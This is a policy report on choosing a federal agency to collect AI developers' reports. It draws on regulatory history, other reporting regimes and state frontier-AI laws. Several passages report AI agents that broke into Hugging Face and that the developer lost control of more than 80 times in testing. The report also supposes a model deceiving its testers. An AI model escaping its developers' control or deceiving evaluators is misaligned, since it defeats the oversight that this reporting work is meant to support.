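Four of the six candidates to run a reporting regime belong to departments that also help American AI companies grow. Many reformers believe that an agency told to promote an industry will regulate it weakly. That belief led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar to break up the offshore oil regulator in 2010. Agencies with both jobs seem to perform somewhat worse than others, but separating the jobs has often disappointed the people who asked for it.

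### Why promotion might weaken regulation

The simplest explanation is that the goals conflict. An official who must both raise oil production and prevent unsafe drilling falls behind on production every time she stops a rig. Oil companies complain about the delay immediately, but she gets no credit for preventing a blowout.

Financial incentives can also bias a regulator toward industry. Congress let the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the offshore regulator that Salazar broke up, spend some of the rent from oil leases, so more leasing made its budget more secure. Officials may also hope to work for the companies they oversee. In May 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that an MMS inspector in Louisiana had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with the company, and had found no violations. An inspector with no promotional duties could do the same,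 so dividing an agency does little to solve this problem.

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber explains why an agency may neglect one of its tasks even if its staff are neither greedy nor disloyal. He uses a model from economics that treats Congress as an employer and the agency as an employee with several tasks. In this model, the employee will neglect a task if it interferes with the others and the employer cannot easily see how well it was done. The Forest Service, for example, must provide timber and protect wildlife. Logs are easier to count than rare animals, and some observers accuse the service of putting timber first.

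According to Biber, this can happen even if no company has captured the agency and its staff want what Congress wants. Congress cannot be sure of their motives, so it rewards the results it can see. He doubts that agencies will solve the problem by developing better measures, because some goals are hard to measure and staff are attached to their agency's traditional mission.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

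The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one commission responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and for protecting the public from its hazards. In 1961 the commission tried to separate the two jobs by having its regulatory staff report directly to the five commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programs. But the commissioners still directed both sides.

By the early 1970s a dispute over emergency cooling systems had damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation. These systems flood a reactor's core with water if the normal supply fails, but in small-scale tests in Idaho much of the water never reached the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, several of the commission's own experts said they doubted its safety criteria. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and nuclear research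 and weapons to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The new regulator had its first severe test in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and had paid too little attention to the safety of those already running. It also found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which was unsurprising because most of its staff had come from the agency Congress had abolished.

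An agency that only regulates can still face outside pressure to promote its industry. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC still has no program to promote nuclear power, but its officials know that the politicians who oversee them want more reactors.

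### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 to remedy the neglect of royalty collection. The U.S. Geological Survey had previously collected the royalties that companies owed on federal oil and gas. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the head of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called royalties "a buried mission" there. MMS also took over offshore leasing and safety.

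The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers and starting an oil leak that lasted 87 days. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the presidential commission that investigated wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and lacked money and technical expertise. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) blamed the agency's structure more directly, arguing that Watt's merger had created a dangerous conflict of interest. It also noted that MMS had issued permits in breach of its own rules and let companies draft regulations. Salazar agreed that the missions conflicted, and by October 2011 separate offices handled royalties, leasing and safety.

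Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar who studied the agency in detail, disagreed with much of this. In the worst scandals before the spill, MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company staff. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarizes his argument that most of this misconduct took place in the royalty unit, which worked in a different part of the country from the safety regulators. The Louisiana inspector's job talks were an exception. Congress had also questioned MMS about revenue for years while paying little attention to safety.

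Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, accepts that MMS favored drilling over safety but mainly blames politicians and voters who wanted more oil. If he is right, a separate safety bureau would face the same pressure, and there is some evidence that the new bureau did. GAO found in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In 2019 the bureau, which had no leasing or royalty duties, relaxed parts of its 2016 well control rule after Trump ordered a review.

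On July 10, 2026, the administration recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept royalties separate. Interior argued that the 2010 disaster was mainly the result of failures by companies, and that the two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems. Testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee in January 2011 had also attributed the disaster to a series of oversights and mistakes on the rig. But company failures are a weak defense of the old combined agency, since a safety regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes.

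The coordination argument for the merger is better. The head of the industry's trade association, quoted in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, said that two agencies administering the same law can produce inconsistencies and delays. Critics worry about other changes happening alongside the merger. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. Schuler (2026) noted in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that Congress has also required 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades.

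The merged bureau will therefore have a sales schedule that anyone can check and a safety duty that is much harder to judge. The two bureaus carried out about 12,000 inspections in 2025, but that count is a poor measure of how thorough they were. Biber's theory predicts that the sales will take place on time and the inspections will get shorter.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as to keep it safe. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida after a fire broke out in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had urged the FAA in 1988 to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds of that type. The FAA had refused because of the cost to airlines.

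That October Congress removed the duty to promote aviation, in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but the change was smaller than the title suggested. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they were responding to public perceptions of a conflict and did not want the FAA to change its organization or functions. They also kept a clause telling the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Biber cited that clause in 2009 as an example of an agency being given conflicting goals.

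Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX later tested the reform. The first was in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, and together they killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA. A House committee's staff concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that its managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the planes, but the agency let them keep flying.

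The dual mandate may still be to blame, if the FAA kept its old habits after the law changed. Another explanation is that Boeing knew far more about the plane than the FAA did, and that Congress kept pressing the agency to delegate more, most recently three weeks before the first crash. Both explanations could be true, and this case cannot separate their effects. The FAA was not a failure in general. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American airline's passenger flight killed more than one person.

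### What the statistics show

Three famous failures are a poor sample, because people rarely investigate the structure of an agency whose industry has avoided major failures. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. He used the part of the score that rated, from 0 to 100, whether a program had met its goals.

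The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other programs averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points after he allowed for funding and political leanings, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups overlap a good deal. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked combined agency would outscore a randomly picked agency from the other group more than a third of the time.

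The combined agencies scored about as badly on their other work (48.2) as on regulation (49.0). This counts against the claim that they sacrifice regulation to promotion, because an agency doing so should be good at promotion. But the scores measured progress toward goals that each agency and the budget office had written down. They might not reflect neglect of goals that nobody could measure, which are the goals Biber worries about.

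The scores have other weaknesses. They came from President George W. Bush's budget office, and agencies with a more conservative reputation did noticeably better. "Other programs" could also mean research grants or loans, which carry no duty to help the regulated industry. Carrigan (2018) addressed that point in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finding that agencies with several missions struggle largely because they have to take conflicting positions toward the same people or companies. These conflicts leave staff unsure what matters most.

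In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan used a formal model to show that an agency with competing missions can do better than two separate ones if the tasks need close coordination. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke made a similar argument in 2010, when Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Fed. He said that supervising banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed as the central bank. Congress let the Fed keep the job.

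### How the government promotes AI

Commerce runs the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data center equipment, AI models, security and applications, and the government helps sell the selected packages abroad, partly with federal loans and guarantees. The department's trade promotion arm manages the program, while BIS must decide whether the same exports need licenses. Both report to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could therefore be helping to sell a model to a foreign government while the department is receiving a report from its developer that the model had deceived its testers.

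The government also has a financial interest in the chip industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take just under 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel was already due to receive. The government will generally vote its shares with Intel's board. It also planned a 25 percent charge on Nvidia's H200 sales to China. If Chinese buyers had paid $25,000 each for the 880,000 chips Commerce had approved by May 2026, a charge on all of them would have raised $5.5 billion, more than 20 times BIS's annual budget. BIS would not have kept the money, so its staff would have gained little, but a secretary who has to report to the president on revenue would care about it.

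At the Energy Department, the main program is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department needs the companies' models and chips to do that, and it also wants to host their data centers. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centers and power plants, and it hoped the first would be running by the end of 2027. If one of these data centers passed the threshold for reporting a cluster, the department would be both the owner's landlord and its inspector. It would know the cluster existed, which is useful, but it would also have a reason to avoid a dispute with its tenant.

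Any reporting law would cover perhaps 25 companies, and the ones the government most wants to help are also the ones whose reports matter most. Carrigan's 2018 finding suggests that this kind of overlap does the most harm. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), by contrast, dealt with dozens of oil companies, so an official could be strict with one of them without endangering national policy.

### Collecting reports is not the same as restricting

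An agency's power to collect reports burdens an industry much less than a power to stop its work. BIS expected each developer to spend about 333 hours a year on reporting, which would not delay development. Some of the information would help officials who promote the industry, since knowing where clusters are planned would let them arrange electricity. Biber argues that tasks are less likely to suffer when they help each other. BIS has collected chemical companies' declarations since 1999 in a department that also promotes American chemical exports, and there is little sign that the promotion has compromised the declarations.

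The later steps of a reporting regime are different, as the table shows.

| Duty | Conflict with promoting AI | Can outsiders tell how well the agency does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving notices and registering clusters | Slight | Yes, by counting the filings |
| Questioning developers and checking their answers | Moderate; it takes engineers' time and may embarrass a company | Hardly; nobody sees the question that staff did not ask |
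| Penalizing late or false filings | Strong | Partly; fines are public but dropped cases usually are not |
| Warning other agencies or allies about a model | Strong; it could end an export sale | Hardly; the filings are secret |

An agency that promotes AI would therefore probably collect the reports on time and do little with them. It would still look successful from outside, because it could tell Congress every year that all the companies had filed. The chemical program has international inspections to guard against this, which AI reporting would lack.

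The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's account. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the MCAS flight-control system, and that airlines' manuals and pilot training left the system out as a result. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. A developer's description of its model's abilities could be wrong in the same way, and only officials willing to annoy the developer would find out.

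### Remedies

#### Separate agencies

Splitting the jobs of promoting and regulating an industry between agencies removes the conflict between them for every official except the president. The split is more disruptive when the two staffs need each other more. In offshore drilling, the people who lease the seabed and the people who check the wells review many of the same plans, so the split caused real friction. In AI, the people who market American technology abroad don't need to see training plans, so separating them from the reporting staff would cause little disruption. Separating the reporting staff from CAISI's testers or BIS's chip specialists would cause much more.

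Congress should also make the split itself. A secretary's order separated leasing from safety in 2011, and another reversed that 15 years later. Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission by statute, and that division has lasted more than half a century.

#### Separate reporting lines

A smaller change would keep one department but give the regulators their own chain of command. The Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1961, but it was not enough to satisfy Congress. MMS kept its royalty and safety staffs well apart, and Carrigan thinks this largely protected one from the other. In both agencies, the two sides still reported to the same leadership. At Commerce, both would report to the secretary, so the law would have to limit the secretary's powers. It could bar the secretary from reading individual filings, reassigning the regulatory office's staff or ordering the office to drop a case.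 Without such limits, a separate chain of command would mostly prevent interference by middle managers, who are not the main worry.

#### A protected head

Since *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing the head of an office that enforces a reporting law. It can still require Senate confirmation and make the reporting law the head's only responsibility. After the financial crisis, Congress created a vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve so that one senior official would answer for bank regulation. The post stayed empty for seven years while other governors did the work, so creating a post does not guarantee that anyone will fill it.

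#### Outside review

Biber describes two ways to use another agency as a check. The agency can only comment on decisions, or it can have the power to block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service has something like blocking power, because other agencies must consult it before they take actions that could wipe out an endangered species. Biber expects blocking power to be more effective, but it brings more lawsuits and delay.

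The accident investigators who warned the FAA about cargo holds could only comment. The FAA ignored them for eight years and changed its rule after 110 people had died. Even a reviewer who could only comment on AI reporting would need to read the filings, which would create another place where secrets could leak. If the reporting office were in Commerce, that department's inspector general could review it with a few cleared staff and technical help from CAISI. The inspector general could sample closed files each year, check whether the office had asked the obvious questions, and send the results to Congress. Presidents can dismiss inspectors general too, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, so Congress might prefer to give the job to GAO, which works for Congress.

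## What other mandatory reporting regimes show

Other reporting regimes already use some of these remedies. Banks report to one agency and are overseen by others, and pilots report their mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. Hedge funds file with a regulator that shares the data under strict rules. Three states have had to choose an office to receive reports from AI developers, and New York changed its choice within months.

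### Suspicious activity reports

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with about 300 employees. Casinos, stockbrokers and money transfer companies file too. FinCEN received 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). To read them all, each employee would have to get through more than 60 every working day.

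FinCEN therefore leaves most of the reading to others. According to its review of fiscal 2024, it lets selected police and federal agencies search the database directly, and that year it also gave its customers nearly 400 analytical reports of its own. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* explains that FinCEN has delegated checking banks' compliance to the agencies that already supervise them. Those agencies cited about 23 percent of their banks for violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations involved serious weaknesses, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

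FinCEN has still imposed large penalties under this division of work. According to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, it imposed over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had left trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. FinCEN and a bank supervisor had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity, but that fine did not fix the problem.

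Auditors have had more trouble finding out what the reports achieve. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped, according to MeriTalk's account of a GAO study. Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish statistics on the subject, but the office that drafted them did not consult the department's statistical official, GAO found. About 15.4 percent of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 had direct links to bank reports, according to RegReport (2024). At the IRS's criminal division, the main subjects of nearly 80 percent of investigations appeared in suspicious activity reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Neither figure shows how often a report started the case, because both could include investigations that agents opened for other reasons before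 searching the database.

In October 2025 FinCEN told banks to file fewer reports (Rubenfeld, 2025, *FinCEN continues US deregulatory push, telling banks to file fewer reports*). Banks have long filed on doubtful cases because examiners punish a missing report far more often than a useless one.

Wide access also raises the risk of leaks. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reports that in 2020 GAO wanted more law enforcement agencies to be able to use the reports, and that FinCEN's director replied that the bureau already gave them extensive support. Days earlier, BuzzFeed News and a consortium of journalists had begun publishing stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. A FinCEN adviser had passed them to a reporter and later went to prison. An AI agency with about 320 filings a year could read every one itself and would have little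 reason to give so many people access.

### Company ownership reports

Criminals often hide money in companies whose real owners nobody has recorded. GAO reported in 2006 that most states did not ask for owners' names when someone formed a company. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, faulted the United States for the same gap. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill.

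The act required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Willful violations carried daily fines and up to two years in prison. FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file in the first year. Roughly ten million had done so by early December 2024, when a federal judge in Texas blocked the requirement nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted the order the next month.

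On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against American companies or their owners. Later that month, FinCEN exempted them altogether, in a rule that took effect before the public could comment. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file ownership reports, which cut the number of companies covered by more than 99 percent.

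The Corporate Transparency Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies from reporting without asking Congress, if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree that the reports would not be useful or in the public interest. Two-thirds of each chamber had voted for the law, but its reach depended on three officials the president could dismiss. The Treasury reasonably objected to the burden on millions of honest small-business owners. There was little evidence that the reports justified this burden, because FinCEN was still giving investigators access to the database in stages and nobody had measured how useful the reports were.

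The burden argument is much weaker for 25 AI companies, but the exemption clause points to a risk in the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary could likewise exempt most developers without a vote in Congress by raising the compute threshold. A safer clause would let the agency add companies on its own but require Congress to approve any change that removed them.

### Pilots who report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots,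 took over the reports in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports, remove the names and alert the FAA to hazards. Each person who files gets a dated slip as proof. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can use the slip to avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

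Reporting to the aviation system is voluntary, so it does not show how to handle a company that refuses to file. It is relevant to the choice of agency because a law can require a developer to submit a form but cannot easily make it be candid. The most valuable AI reports may describe things that nearly went wrong, which only the company's engineers know about. A developer reporting on its own model, like a pilot reporting on a flight, may have something to lose by telling the truth, whereas a bank reports on its customers and loses little.

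NASA's neutrality is only part of the explanation, though. Under the separate Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report to a committee that includes an FAA representative. They use it heavily because the FAA has promised not to punish most of what they admit. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was learning too little from the program and needed to keep it from turning into an amnesty.

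Honest reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that FAA records showed 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021. Voluntary reports had described such encounters for more than a decade.

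### Private funds and Form PF

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted regulators to see risks building up in hedge funds and other private funds, which disclose little to the public. Since 2012, investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that manage at least $150 million in such funds have had to file Form PF. Roughly 4,000 advisers report on around 50,000 funds. Most file once a year, but the largest hedge fund advisers file quarterly. Since late 2023, these largest advisers have also had to report certain emergencies, such as very large losses, within 72 hours.

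The SEC receives the forms, reads them and punishes advisers who don't file. By law it shares them with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, and other agencies can ask for them. The recipients must keep the data confidential, and the public cannot get it through the Freedom of Information Act. Congress can see it only after agreeing to confidentiality. AI developers would probably want a similar clause, since a House committee chairman has released export license records.

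Combining all the jobs in one agency did not make enforcement quick. In June 2018, six years after the first filings, the SEC announced penalties against 13 advisers that had failed to file for several years. Each paid $75,000, which is very little for a firm that manages at least $150 million. The SEC may have decided that bringing firms into the system mattered more than punishing them, and that approach has some merit in the first year or two.

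Form PF has a flaw that AI officials should study. In 2015, Mark Flood, Phillip Monin and Lina Bandyopadhyay of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research created simulated funds and worked out what each would report. Funds with quite different risks could submit similar answers because the questions left so much room for choice. AI test scores can also hide differences in risk when developers run the same test under different conditions. The researchers worked outside the SEC, which is a good reason to let a second technical agency examine the filings.

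Form PF also shows how an agency can delay a duty without repealing it. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission expanded the form in February 2024, with the changes to take effect in March 2025. By September 2025 they had postponed that date three times, most recently to October 2026.

### The states' choices for frontier AI

#### California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which manages the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Large developers must also send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal that takes both kinds of report and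 is also open to the public. The attorney general enforces the law.

Legislators wanted severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is an emergency manager's job, and Cal OES already runs the state's cybersecurity center, but the analysis doesn't compare it with other offices. Cal OES has 1,914 positions in the governor's 2026–27 budget, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Its record with technology is mixed, though a portal for a handful of companies is a far smaller project than its replacement of the state's 911 system. In 2018 it expected to finish that replacement by 2022 for $132 million, but it has since spent $456.6 million and now expects to finish in 2030.

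The first large test of California's reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which thought it far from clear whether the breach had triggered a duty to report. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself and has since asked California for a stronger law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

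The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned much more by investigating. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that he subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and he sued it on November 16. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had told the public. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not depend on the reporting law. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

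In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' report, released on November 18, also proposes state safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will largely decide whether to adopt the proposals.

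The number of reports Cal OES has received is not yet public. Its first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If five large developers have each filed a risk summary every quarter, Cal OES would have 15 to 20 by now. It may have received few or no incident reports, given how much harm the definition of an incident requires.

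#### New York and Illinois

New York's first choices resembled California's. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to send audit reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, would have monitored compliance.

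In March 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. She had objected that the original bill imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection explains the change in companies' duties better than it explains the choice of department. The department does have relevant experience, because it already requires banks to report hacks within 72 hours and has fined large banks. It now has authority over AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, as Alston & Bird notes.

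The office, known as DIGIT, will run separate channels for incident reports and for summaries of in-house risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 in urgent cases. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new $55 million center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center's funding is more than five times what CAISI gets in a year, although it is not an annual budget.

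Illinois put the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of its law, and the agency will consult the attorney general, according to KPMG. The law also requires independent audits. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither state has any compulsory incident reports yet. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

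All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so changing the receiving office would not have brought in the Hugging Face report. The deadlines differ, and a developer could have to file the same report within three days in New York and within 15 in California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's law allows Cal OES to send reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, so a federal agency could ask for them now.

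*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's law is mainly meant to gather evidence for later policy, and that officials must be able to check what companies tell them. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, so an emergency office can evidently recruit some AI specialists, though one hire is a small sample.

### Lessons for choosing an agency

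| Regime | Who receives the reports | Who punishes missing or false reports | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN | Bank supervisors, FinCEN and prosecutors | 4.7 million in fiscal 2024 |
| Company ownership | FinCEN | FinCEN and prosecutors; American companies now exempt | About 10 million by December 2024 |
| Aviation safety | NASA | Nobody punishes a missing report | About 100,000 a year |
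| Form PF | SEC | SEC | Roughly 4,000 advisers |
| California AI law | Cal OES | Attorney general | Not yet public |
| New York AI law | Financial Services | Financial Services | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois AI law | Emergency management agency | Attorney general has a role | Begins January 2027 |

One agency can receive reports while another enforces the duty to file them, as happens with banks, pilots, and the pipeline operators that report to CISA under another agency's orders. The enforcer still needs a reliable way to learn that a report is missing. Bank supervisors have examiners who visit regularly, but California's attorney general had to rely on news of the attack and a company's own disclosures. A federal law that divides the work should therefore give the enforcer its own inspectors or a list of the incidents that the receiving office has heard about.

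The rules on what to report have mattered at least as much as the choice of agency. California's harm threshold kept the Hugging Face attack out of its reporting system, while banks facing vague standards and fearing punishment have sent FinCEN far more reports than its staff can read. A federal bill should require companies to report a loss of control even if it hurts nobody, and should include a short list of triggers that their engineers can recognize quickly.

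Agencies also tend to neglect using the reports they collect. FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports helped, and years of warnings about helicopters near Reagan National did not prevent a collision. From the first day, an AI agency should record what it did with each filing, whether it asked a question, warned another agency or took no action. Auditors could check that record, and the agency could use it to defend the program against proposals to narrow it.

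#### What the evidence contradicts

Writing a reporting duty into law protects it from a change of government only if the law also limits the agency's power to grant exemptions and postpone deadlines. BIS lost its 2024 AI rule because a president rescinded the executive order behind it. The ownership reporting duty was in a statute, but FinCEN exempted nearly every company from it within three months of the same president's return to office. The law on chemical plants lasted until Congress let it expire.

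The evidence also suggests that companies can be honest with an agency that has the power to punish them. Airline employees report their own mistakes to a committee that includes an FAA member because they trust the promise of leniency. A developer might do the same if the law gave it credit for reporting promptly and penalized concealment much more heavily. But the airline program deals with thousands of individuals making ordinary mistakes, and nobody has tested such a promise on a company with a multibillion-dollar model to protect.

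Giving every job to one agency does not guarantee enforcement either. The SEC had the forms, the investigators and the legal power, but still took six years to penalize advisers who had not filed. TD Bank paid a far larger penalty under a system that splits the same jobs among several agencies, although the bank's size and criminal conduct explain much of the difference.

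## Comparing the agencies and dividing the duties

Congress can give the whole reporting regime to one agency or divide it among several, as it has in banking and aviation. Dividing it makes more sense if no single agency can do the whole job well, so the comparison starts with how well each of the six candidates could do it alone.

### Scoring the six candidates

The table scores each candidate from 0 to 4 on each criterion. A 0 means the agency would start with almost nothing, a 2 means it has part of what the job needs, and a 4 means it could do the job now. The scores cover the first two years after a law passes, because the first filings will arrive before a new body has had time to grow. A high score for political exposure means the agency is well protected from it. The scores are judgments, and a careful reader could score many of them a point higher or lower.

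| Candidate | Technical capacity | Handling secrets | Enforcement culture | Protection from politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 2: knows chips better than models | 2: protects trade secrets well, but has little room for classified files | 3: fines large firms and inspects in person | 1: the secretary can reverse its decisions |
| CAISI | 3: tests frontier models, with a small staff | 1: handles the unclassified evaluations | 0: has never fined or compelled anyone | 1: the White House can change its leadership quietly |
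| New Commerce office | 1: would have to borrow experts | 1: would have to borrow secure rooms | 2: has no habits yet, and could hire BIS investigators | 1: its head would answer to the secretary |
| Energy Department | 3: has weapons scientists and supercomputers, but little experience of commercial AI training | 4: has thousands of cleared scientists in approved rooms | 1: rarely polices private companies | 1: its secretary needs the developers' help |
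| Homeland Security | 2: understands break-ins better than training plans | 2: has strong legal shields and a recent breach | 1: prefers helping companies to punishing them | 0: has lost staff and directors in political fights |
| New independent agency | 1: would start with nobody, but could pay well | 0: would have no rooms or cleared staff | 2: has no record, but could copy the FTC | 2: has no secretary above it, though the president can dismiss its members |

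### Three ways to weight the scores

With equal weights, a candidate's total is the sum of its four scores, out of a possible 16. A lawmaker who cares most about keeping training methods from foreign spies could count the secrecy score three times, giving it half the total weight. A lawmaker who worries most about favors for companies could do the same with political protection. The sums below list the scores in the order of the columns above.

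| Candidate | Equal weights | Secrecy first | Protection from politics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 3 + 12 + 1 + 1 = 17 | 3 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 11 |
| BIS | 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 2 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 12 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Homeland Security | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 6 + 1 + 0 = 9 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| CAISI | 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
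| New Commerce office | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| New independent agency | 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 2 + 6 = 9 |

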